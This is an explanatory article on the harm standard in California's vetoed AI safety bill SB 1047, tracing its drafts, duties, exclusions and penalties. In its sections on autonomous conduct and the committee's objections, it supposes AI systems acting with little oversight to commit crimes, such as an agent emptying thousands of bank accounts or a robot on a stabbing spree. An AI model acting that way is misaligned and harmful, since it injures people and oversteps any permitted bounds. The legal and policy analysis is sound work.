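# The "cause or materially enable" harm standard in California's SB 1047

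## What was SB 1047, and what did it ask of AI developers?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. It would have required companies that train these models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that cripples a power grid. The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so no regulator or court ever applied or interpreted it.

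The bill remains of interest because its drafters had to decide when an AI developer should be held responsible for a disaster that someone else causes with the developer's model. The duties they wrote concerned harms that a model might "cause or materially enable", but they did not define "materially enable". Much of the argument about the bill's breadth is about what those two words would have covered.

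### Authors, votes and dates

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. Wiener's office lists this bill's sponsors in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode Justice.

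Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Resistance grew in the Assembly, where the privacy committee approved it 8–0 in June, the judiciary committee 9–1 in July and the appropriations committee 11–3 in August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records that the full Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's changes, and accepted them 30–9 the next day. The bill reached the governor on 9 September.

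Wiener and the committees amended the bill ten times before final passage, and some of those amendments changed the harm standard. The duties and definitions below come from the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

### Which models, and which people

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model could become one through its original training or through fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model by exposing it to additional data. Original training qualified a model if it used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

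A model had to pass both the computing test and the cost test. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the computing thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. The thresholds were high for the time. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the target as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

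Copies counted too. A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes made after training that did not involve fine-tuning, such as new tools or the removal of safeguards;
- a copy with fine-tuning below the computing threshold;
- a copy in combination with other software.

The last item is so broad that it seems to cover even a customer-service program or a coding assistant that runs on a covered model. Read literally, the third item covers only fine-tuning that costs *more* than $10 million but stays under the computing threshold, which would leave ordinary, cheaper fine-tunes outside both definitions. The committee's June summary had no such cost condition, so this may well have been a drafting error.

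A "developer" was the person or company that did the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one above the thresholds. A business that only built a product on someone else's model was not a developer, and neither was a user. Government bodies could not be developers because the bill excluded them from its definition of a "person". Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had separate duties, mainly to find out who their customers were and whether they meant to train a covered model.

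The main duties fell on the few companies that developed the original models, but anyone could end up with those models or their derivatives, which is why the phrase "cause or materially enable" mattered so much.

### Three ideas from the law of harm

A law that holds a maker responsible for harm needs a causal link between the product and the harm, because otherwise the maker would be liable for any harm in which the product happened to be present. The simplest link is *but-for cause*, which means the harm would not have happened without the product. For example, a model is not a but-for cause of an attack if the attacker would have made the same weapon on the same day without its help. "Materially enable" clearly covers more than a model that does the damage by itself. Whether it also reaches beyond but-for cause is a harder question, and the answer depends on California's case law.

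*Reasonable care* is the care that a reasonably careful person would take in the same situation. The standard applies to a developer's conduct rather than the outcome, so a developer can meet it and still see its model misused, or fall short of it even if no harm follows. Under most of SB 1047's central duties, developers had to take reasonable care about the risk that a model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it listed.

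### Before training

The first duties applied before a developer began training a covered model. The developer had to put in place cybersecurity strong enough for the risks, including protection against advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded, patient intruders. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

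The bill's main requirement was a written *safety and security protocol*. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to state how the developer would test the model and its derivatives, how the tests dealt with changes people might make after training, and when the developer would order a full shutdown. Its requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

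The developer then had to carry out its protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the document every year. It had to publish a copy, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version. The bill let developers write their own protocols without the state's advance approval, but a weak protocol would have counted against a developer in court.

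### Before release, and the ban

The developer had to meet a second set of duties before releasing the model or using it. Use inside the company also counted, unless it was only for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law.

At this point the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, could be traced to those models.

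The bill also prohibited developers from using or releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The word "unreasonable" meant that the ban tolerated some risk. The ban covered even derivatives outside the developer's control, so a company that published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have had to consider what strangers might do with modified copies.

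### Audits, reports and enforcement

Developers also had annual duties after release. From 1 January 2026, each developer had to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. Each year it also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to include an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and of the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first use or release.

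Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Examples included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

The Attorney General could enforce these requirements through civil lawsuits seeking an injunction, damages, punitive damages and civil penalties. A first violation carried a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and a later violation up to 30 percent. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. The bill gave victims no express right to sue, but it left their claims under other laws intact. It also voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

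These penalties had their own causal condition, which is easy to confuse with the main one. They applied to a violation that "causes" death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that amounts to an imminent threat to public safety. That clause does not include "materially enable". It also concerned harm caused by the developer's *violation*, whereas the duties concerned harm from the *model*, and the harm did not have to reach the scale of a critical harm. The phrase "cause or materially enable" therefore mostly governed what a developer had to foresee and guard against, and only indirectly what it could be penalized for.

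A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed risk. Under the bill, these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer without making it immune.

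### The veto

By September 2024, AI companies and researchers were divided over the bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among its opponents, along with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, supported it. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after some of the company's proposed amendments were added.

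In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, and that a law aimed only at large ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted any such framework to keep pace with the technology and to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

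Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach might be warranted.

Newsom did not cite the harm standard as a reason for his veto. The words "cause or materially enable" do not appear in his letter, and he did not object to the bill's treatment of causation, liability for the acts of third parties or the definition of critical harm. His remark about "basic functions" comes nearest, but it concerns which uses of a large model should create duties, not how closely a model must be connected to a disaster.

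Newsom almost certainly had the opportunity to object to the standard's breadth in his veto message. In a coalition letter of August 2024, the technology trade association CCIA (2024) had complained that the definition of critical harms was too broad. It also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a critical harm arising from "future intervening acts of a third party". Newsom may have found that argument unpersuasive, or he may have had enough reasons for the veto without it. A veto message need not list every objection, so the omission tells us little about whether the standard was sound, but it does make the veto poor evidence that the standard was fatally broad.

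Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not given this feedback while there was still time to change the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He then convened a working group on frontier models to draft a policy framework. In 2025, Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53.

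## What did the final text count as a critical harm?

Section 22602(g) of the bill's final text defines "critical harm" with a list of four kinds of harm and a list of three exclusions. All four kinds must be "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". A nerve-agent attack that kills thousands of people therefore counts as a critical harm only if a covered model or derivative caused or materially enabled it.

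The definition of critical harm already includes the phrase "caused or materially enabled", so most of the duties state that link twice. A developer had to guard against the risk that its model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, which is itself defined as a harm that a covered model caused or materially enabled. The repetition usually changes nothing, but it could matter when two models are involved, for example if one company's model helps someone build a second covered model and the second one does the damage. The drafters had such chains in mind, since the safety protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another.

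Because the bill left "materially enabled" undefined, even its supporters interpreted the phrase slightly differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* took it to mean a significant contribution that was "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". In *my takes on sb 1047*, the AI researcher Leo Gao, who had checked his understanding with a law professor, thought the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. Gao's test is stricter, because a contribution can be important without being indispensable. The text does not settle which test applies, which leaves the question to California's case law on causation.

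### The four harms

**Weapons.** The first item covers the "creation or use" of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only where mass casualties result. The bill does not define "mass casualties" either. It gives no number and does not say whether injured people count, although the ordinary meaning of "casualty" can include them. An attack that kills four people and injures sixty might or might not qualify.

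The casualties have to happen. If the police seize a finished weapon before anyone uses it, there is no critical harm, though the episode might show that the model posed an unreasonable risk. Creating a weapon can still count even if nobody uses it, because a pathogen could escape from the people making it and cause the casualties. This item has no dollar threshold, so a radiological device that makes a city center unusable for years but kills nobody falls outside it.

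The second type of critical harm is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The $500 million can be the total damage from a series of attacks.

This item has its own causal test, which requires the model to either conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. A model could materially enable an attack in other ways, such as by writing messages that trick an employee into giving up a password. If the model did only that, the attack probably falls outside this item, even if the attacker depended heavily on the help.

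The final text does not define "precise instructions." Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill from the start, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that, depending on what the term means, users could already trick nearly all AI models into giving such instructions, and that courts would have to decide its meaning. Working attack code would surely qualify and a general account of how attackers break into power companies surely would not, but a list of unpatched weaknesses in a particular utility's software is somewhere in between. Ball also described providing the instructions as a critical harm in itself, but under the text they count only if an attack follows and causes mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

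**Autonomous conduct.** The third item has the same thresholds but does not require critical infrastructure. It covers conduct by an AI model acting with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. It must also be conduct that, if a human did it, would be a crime under the state's Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

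The comparison with a human criminal is meant to distinguish between an AI agent that steals from bank accounts and one that merely malfunctions. It is hard to apply because crimes of this kind depend on a state of mind, and the text does not specify whose state of mind a court should consider. A court could imagine a human who did the same acts for the same apparent purpose, or it could look for something like intent in the model itself. The first approach seems more workable, but the wording leaves it open to dispute.

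The model that does the damage under this item need not be a covered model. The item refers to "an artificial intelligence model", so it could include destruction by a small, cheap model, as long as a covered model materially enabled the result.

**Comparable harms.** The last item is a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" that are as severe as the first three. It sets no dollar threshold and doesn't require a particular method of attack or a harm of the same kind as the others. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, an overview for developers, called the whole definition "expansive", and this item is the best evidence for that. The contaminated city center would probably qualify. So might the bombing of a dam planned with a model's help, which involves neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed weapons.

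The catch-all has limits. A commenter on Gao's post asked why voice-cloning fraud could not count, since fraud can cause $500 million of losses. Losses of that size would not be enough on their own. The autonomous-conduct item does not apply if human fraudsters direct the model, and the cyberattack item does not apply unless they attack critical infrastructure. To fall under the catch-all, the fraud would have to be a grave harm to public *safety and security*, which poorly describes a large number of private financial losses. A court would probably read the catch-all in light of the three items before it, although the bill also included an instruction to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

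### The three exclusions

A harm did not count if it came from information in a model's output that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". This exclusion covered only information, so it would not have applied if a model carried out an attack itself, even using techniques found in textbooks.

The other source of the information could not be a covered model or a derivative of one. Smaller and older AI models were not covered, so information an ordinary person could get from them would have counted as public, and the exclusion would have applied to more information as those models improved. A developer could not, however, have invoked the exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model gave out the same information, even if millions of people used that model every day.

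The phrase "accessible by an ordinary person" is hard to interpret. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained what the bill's promoters intended by it. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that the exclusion for such information should not protect information that only people with highly specialized skills could reach. His example was a model that synthesizes obscure virology papers into a way to make and release a bioweapon, which would count as a critical harm.

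An ordinary person can download virology papers but lacks the ability to find the right ones, understand them and put them together. The text does not specify whether that makes the information inaccessible. Commenters on Gao's post disagreed. One argued that a developer could be liable for public facts if they were beyond an ordinary person. Another replied that the test was whether people could get the information, not whether they already knew it. Since models outside the bill's scope already explain almost everything on record, this commenter thought a covered model would have to do something close to original intellectual work before the exclusion stopped applying.

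Calvin's reading seems better, because "by an ordinary person" adds very little to "publicly accessible" if a collection of technical papers is enough. But the second commenter had a point about smaller models, because if a smaller model could have guided an amateur through the same papers to the same result, the exclusion would apply on Calvin's reading too.

Even if the exclusion did not apply, the harm would count only if the developer's model had caused or materially enabled it. One participant in the same discussion described an attacker who could easily have hired an unscrupulous expert at an affordable price. A model that merely translated the jargon for that attacker probably made no material contribution. Gao suggested that a model that halves the cost of making a bioweapon probably does not materially enable the harm, because a determined terrorist would pay double, while one that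 cuts the cost a hundredfold probably does. These numbers are his own guesses and do not appear in the bill.

**Combined software.** When someone had combined a covered model with other software, including other models, a harm was excluded if the covered model "did not materially contribute" to making that software able to cause the harm or materially enable it. The clause uses "materially" twice without explaining it. It also introduces the verb "contribute" and leaves unclear whether a material contribution is less than material enabling.

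The exclusion still has an effect, because a covered model combined with other software was itself a derivative. Suppose criminals build a tool to attack water systems and add a covered model to translate its menus. The combination is a derivative and causes the harm, so the harm seems to meet the opening words of the definition even though the model did nothing that mattered to the attack. The exclusion keeps such a harm from counting as critical.

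A harm also did not count unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it. The definition's opening words already applied the "caused or materially enabled" test to the model, and this exclusion applied the same test to the developer's conduct.

The change makes little difference for an unmodified model, because if the model materially enabled an attack, creating and releasing it almost certainly did too. It matters more when someone else has altered the model. Calvin described a malicious actor who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The altered copy may well cause a catastrophe, but the original developer's work made no real difference to it, and the exclusion was meant to confirm that the developer is not responsible. The word "storage" covers theft, so a developer could not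 escape responsibility merely because its model was stolen from its servers rather than released.

Mowshowitz wrote that harms counted only if the developer *and its failure to take reasonable care* caused or materially enabled them, but the exclusion does not mention a failure to take care. If a perfectly careful release materially enabled a critical harm, the harm would still count. The developer's care would matter at a different stage, when a court decided whether the developer had broken one of its duties.

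Only the public-information exclusion gave courts a test that did not depend on the word "materially", which the bill left undefined. The other two exclusions mainly undid the effects of a very wide definition of "derivative", and how far they did so depended on what "materially" meant.

### Where the phrase applied

The phrase or a close variant appears throughout the bill. The table lists the places where it affected what a developer or the state had to do.

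| Provision | Subject | Wording of the link to critical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 22602(c)(4) | Safety incidents | Unauthorized use "to cause or materially enable" |
| 22603(a)(3)(A) | Aim of the safety protocol | Unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" |
| 22603(a)(3)(C) | What the tests must evaluate | Unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" |
| 22603(a)(3)(E) | Use of the model to modify or create others | A manner that "may cause or materially enable" |
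| 22603(a)(8) | Other preventive measures | Unreasonable risks of "causing or materially enabling" |
| 22603(b)(1) | Assessment before release | "Reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling" |
| 22603(b)(3) | Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent "causing or materially enabling" |
| 22603(c) | Ban on use and release | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" |
| 22603(f)(2) | Annual statement | Harms it "may reasonably cause or materially enable" |
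| 22607(a)(1)(B) | Whistleblower reports | Unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" |
| Government Code 11547.6 | State thresholds and guidance | Mostly "causing or materially enabling", once "causing or enabling" |

Almost all of these provisions concern what a model might do, so a developer would have had to apply the phrase to attacks that nobody had yet attempted. The provisions also differ in how likely the harm must be. The assessment before release is about what the model is *capable* of, while the ban depends on whether there is an unreasonable *risk*. A model could be capable of materially enabling a critical harm and still be lawful to release if its safeguards made the risk small enough.

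Incident reports were partly an exception, since one kind of reportable incident was the actual unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm. The definition did not require the developer to be at fault, so a blameless developer would also have had to report incidents. Mowshowitz, however, described them as events that were the developer's fault.

The whistleblower rule protected employees who reported that an AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model", posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. But the bill defined a critical harm as one in which a covered model or derivative played a part. Read literally, the rule would protect an employee who warned about a dangerous small model only if a covered model was somehow involved as well. That would defeat most of the purpose of including other models, so a court would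 probably have read "critical harm" here to mean the four kinds of harm, whether or not a covered model or derivative was involved.

### The missing "materially"

The testing clause, section 22603(a)(3)(C), required a procedure to evaluate whether a covered model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. This wording, which omits "materially," also appears once in the instructions to the state agency that would have updated the computing thresholds.

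A lawyer could argue that the omission of "materially" from the testing clause matters, because courts often presume that a legislature means different things by different words. On that reading, developers had to test for any enabling at all, including help too slight to count under the ban. Ball's criticism shows how the omission could affect how people read the whole bill. In Hyperdimensional, he described the compliance standard that developers would face by quoting the testing clause's phrase "causing or enabling a critical harm".

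Most of this argument fails under the definition of *critical harm*. The tests still concerned a critical harm, and a harm is critical only if a covered model caused or materially enabled it. So "materially" applies even where the clause omits it. The omission would matter only if one model slightly helped with a harm that another covered model materially enabled, and it is hard to believe that the drafters had such a case in mind. The wording is more likely left over from an earlier draft, since the August amendments had changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" elsewhere.

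At most, the difference would have affected the scope of testing. An auditor might have asked why a developer's tests ignored small forms of assistance. The release ban, which would have had far more serious consequences, includes the full phrase.

### Was there a $500 million threshold for penalties?

The civil penalties in section 22606(a)(1) applied when a developer's violation caused harm, such as a death or a theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. That clause contains neither the term "critical harm" nor the $500 million figure.

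Many people nonetheless believed that a developer could be penalized only after a catastrophe. Mowshowitz wrote that the Attorney General could fine a company if its violation "causes or materially enables critical harms", although he quoted the clause itself further down. Gao began his account of penalties with "If a critical harm happens". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, summarized the bill as allowing a lawsuit if a company failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused catastrophic harm. Other accounts of the clause gave no minimum size for the harm. These included Calvin's summary for the bill's sponsor and one by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), which wrote that penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. People argued online about which account was correct.

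The two readings give different results in smaller cases. Suppose a developer carelessly skips the cyberattack tests in its own protocol and releases a model with a weakness that the tests would have revealed and the developer would have fixed. A criminal then uses the model to disable a hospital's computers, killing one patient and causing $3 million in damage. This is not a critical harm, since one death is not mass casualties and the damage is far below $500 million. If penalties required a critical harm, the developer would owe none. Under the wording of section 22606(a)(1), the developer could owe a penalty because it violated the act and the violation caused a death.

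The text clearly favors the reading without a threshold. The drafters used "critical harm" throughout the bill, but here they listed ordinary injuries instead, and "harm to property" has no minimum value.

Still, the people who saw a threshold had some basis for it. The Attorney General first had to prove a violation, and the central duties concerned only critical harms. A developer that had taken reasonable care against mass casualties and $500 million losses, and had met its other duties, would owe no penalty for a model that crashed a customer's database. The $500 million figure therefore helped determine what a developer had to guard against, but not how much damage had to occur before a developer could be penalized.

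The violation also had to *cause* the harm. If the skipped tests would have shown nothing, skipping them did not cause the death. A missing signature on an annual statement would not normally cause a death either. A developer could also have argued that penalties should cover only the kind of harm its duty was meant to prevent, so that it should not be penalized for a burned-out server because it was careless about bioweapons. Courts limit liability for negligence in a similar way, and the argument might have succeeded in some cases. It would have been weak in the hospital case, where the harm is a smaller version of one the bill was plainly meant to prevent.

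The Attorney General could bring an action for any violation of the act and seek an injunction before anyone was hurt. The conditions in section 22606(a)(1) apply only to the civil penalty, and the separate paragraph on injunctions does not mention harm. The bar for an injunction would still have been high because, as Calvin pointed out, California already required a threat of irreparable injury. Some accounts described enforcement more narrowly than the text did. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* reported that the Attorney General could sue only after a model had caused harm, and MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* applied the penalty clause's conditions to civil actions in general.

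## How did the wording change during 2024?

The phrase "cause or materially enable" was added to the bill late. Until June 2024 the bill's central term was "hazardous capability", which was defined by comparing what people could do with a covered model and without one. On 20 June an amendment replaced that comparison with harms "caused or enabled" by a model. By 22 August "enabled" had become "materially enabled", and the definition of critical harm had the form that both houses passed a week later.

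Legislative staff and the bill's sponsors described most of the changes as narrowing or clarifying the text. But one amendment in June and another in August each narrowed an exclusion, which brought more harms within the bill's scope.

The first two rows of the table come from the 5 June draft in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), which shows the old wording beside the new. The third row comes from the marked-up text attached to the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

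| Draft | Link between model and harm | Baseline for comparison | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Capability "to be used to enable" a listed harm | The harm would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | None listed separately |
| 5 June | The same | The same, except that people were assumed to have covered models that qualified for an exemption | None listed separately |
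| 20 June | Harm "caused or enabled" by a covered model or derivative | None, except for information | Information "otherwise publicly accessible" |
| 22 August and final | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or derivative | None stated, except for information | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere; combined software to which the model made no material contribution; harm that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable |

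### "Hazardous capability"

Under the 16 May draft, a covered model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms, and if that harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. This test was counterfactual. For example, suppose someone who wanted to make a nerve agent already had a search engine, a library card and a small AI model. A covered model had a hazardous capability if it would make that person's otherwise infeasible project feasible, but not if it would only save them some reading time.

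The draft's test was looser than but-for cause. A capability was hazardous if the harm would have been much harder to cause without the model, even if an attacker could still have managed it. The capability counted even if nobody ever used it, or if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model to demonstrate it.

The baseline excluded every covered model, not just the developer's own, so a developer could not argue that attackers would otherwise have used a competitor's equally capable system. The draft did not define "significantly" or specify whose difficulty mattered, even though a model that greatly expands what an amateur can do may add almost nothing for a trained chemist.

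Until June, a developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by claiming a *limited duty exemption*. To do so, the developer had to certify before training, under penalty of perjury, that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The counterfactual test therefore helped decide whether the main duties applied. After June, developers had duties for every covered model, and the harm standard determined what they had to guard against.

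Wiener's amendments of 5 June changed the baseline. The comparison was now with a world that lacked any covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", but where people could still use the exempt ones. This narrowed the standard slightly at first and could have narrowed it much more over time. If an exempt model gave a would-be poisoner too little help to count as significant, the next model would be measured against a world in which people already had that help. Several generations of exempt models could together have made an attack far easier, without any one of them having a hazardous capability.

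The new baseline was also circular, because a model was exempt only if it had no hazardous capability, and the definition of hazardous capability depended on which models were exempt. Neither problem had any practical effect, since the wording lasted only fifteen days.

The same amendments narrowed the item on autonomous conduct. It had covered $500 million of damage from anything an AI model did autonomously that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. From 5 June, the conduct had to be something that would violate the Code if a human did it with "the necessary mental state", and it had to cause bodily harm, theft or harm to property.

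### The stabbing robot

The privacy committee took up the bill on 18 June. Its staff complained, among other things, that the bill alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms" and defined the second term only by pointing to its definition of the first. They proposed that the bill refer throughout to a model's capability to cause or enable critical harms.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also objected that the "significantly more difficult" condition excluded too much. It warned that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

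This illustration is awkward because a stabbing spree would rarely do $500 million of damage, and the item on autonomous conduct had no alternative threshold for mass casualties at the time. The Attorney General could also have argued that the listed harm was damage *by an AI model*, which would exclude a stabbing.

The example still shows a real weakness in the condition. A test of difficulty made sense for misuse, where somebody wants the harm to happen and is choosing between tools. When a machine acts on its own, there may be no such person. The robot's creator could have stabbed people but may never have wanted to, in which case the ease of using a knife is irrelevant to whether the robot caused the deaths.

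Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant the condition to cover information that a model could provide but people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote an exclusion for only that case. A harm would not count if it came from "otherwise publicly accessible" information in a covered model's output.

The 20 June wording narrowed the exemption, as the staff said, but this widened the standard. The old comparison had applied to every kind of help, while the new exclusion applied only to information. For example, a group might attack a power company after using a model to write messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords. If any competent writer could have produced the messages, the attack would have been about as easy without the model, so it would not have met the old test. Under the 20 June wording, the model arguably "enabled" the attack,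 and the exclusion would not have applied because nobody could have found those newly written messages elsewhere.

This draft also used "enabled" alone, with no stated minimum for the model's contribution. The 20 June draft clearly has the widest causal link of the versions in the table. Criticism of the bill from that summer may refer to different drafts, so it helps to check which one the critic read.

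The committee's staff admitted that their exclusion was imperfect. They worried that advanced AI would in effect receive the internet's protections under Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. They also recognized that information on the web might have come from another advanced AI, so one model's dangerous output could excuse another's. Wiener promised to keep working with the committee on the language.

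The 20 June draft changed the reach of the bill in several other ways:

- The items on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct gained "mass casualties" as an alternative to $500 million of damage, which widened both.
- Autonomous conduct had to amount to "a serious or violent felony", which narrowed that item.
- The catch-all item covered "grave harms" and no longer "grave threats", which narrowed it, at least on paper.
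- The rule on release became a plain prohibition. The earlier text had told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and the staff thought this arguably required them only to try.

The committee also abolished the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to certify that a model was harmless before training it but could not test it until afterward. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing. It extended the duties to all models covered by the bill instead of moving the certification to a later date, because its staff saw little sense in fully exempting some of them. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

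### From "enabled" to "materially enabled"

Wiener and the Assembly amended the bill three more times, on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. By 22 August, the definition of critical harm covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or derivative. The text sent to the governor has the same definition, according to the California Legislature's comparison of versions. The word "materially" was probably added in August rather than July, since Calvin used the phrase "caused or materially enabled" when he explained the amendments announced on 15 August.

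Adding "materially" in August narrowed the standard in the 20 June draft by restoring a minimum contribution, so trivial help no longer counted. Its effect relative to the spring drafts is less clear, because it did not restore their explicit counterfactual test. "Significantly more difficult" had specified what courts should compare, while "materially enabled" left them to choose a comparison. If a model designed a casing for a radiological device that any machinist could have designed just as well, the spring test would not have been met. Under the final wording, a court might have found that the model materially enabled the attack because the casing was an essential part of the weapon, or it might have found that the model made no difference.

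Another small change in the release ban may have been at least as important. The June draft prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable." Almost any highly capable model *can* contribute to a catastrophe if the circumstances are bad enough. The word "will" shifts the focus to how likely the catastrophe is, taking into account the developer's safeguards, which makes the ban considerably narrower.

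Elsewhere, the new phrase broadened the bill slightly. The June version required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of "causing" a critical harm, and to have safeguards against its "causing" one. The final text added "or materially enabling" to both duties. The practical effect was probably small, because the definition of critical harm already covered harms that a model enabled, but the change ruled out the argument that developers had to assess only what a model might do by itself, not what it might help people do.

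Lawmakers also rewrote two of the four listed harms between 20 June and 22 August. The cyberattack item had included any sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure that a covered model caused or enabled. The August wording narrowed this considerably, to attacks that a model conducted or provided "precise instructions" for. The June wording would have applied to the group that used a model to write deceptive messages, but the August wording probably would not have, however much the messages had helped.

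But lawmakers broadened the item on autonomous conduct. They replaced the requirement of a serious or violent felony with any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, along with soliciting or aiding such a crime. They also replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which covers a system that a person supervises loosely. An AI agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts might have fallen outside the June wording, since ordinary theft is generally not a serious or violent felony in California. The August wording covers it if the losses are large enough.

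By 22 August the definition also excluded harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model itself played no real part in them. The 20 June draft already treated such a combination as a derivative, but it did not have this exclusion. The amendment narrowed the standard, mostly by removing cases that there was no good reason to include.

### The sponsor's account of August

Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, presented the August package of amendments as a response to companies, academics and open-source developers. According to FastDemocracy, the appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments on 15 August, and the amended text followed on 19 August. Calvin's overview lists two changes to the definition of critical harm among the package's "clarifications".

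One was the developer-conduct exclusion, which he illustrated with an attacker who alters a safe model but could "just as easily" have built a dangerous one from scratch. He wrote that ordinary tort law would not hold the original developer responsible in that case, and that the amendment made clear the bill did not override that rule. On his account, the exclusion changed nothing because courts would have reached the same result without it. That may be right, but the June text, with the bare word "enabled", gave developers no such assurance. The exclusion is best seen as a narrowing, and how much it narrowed the bill depends on how cautiously courts would have read the earlier text.

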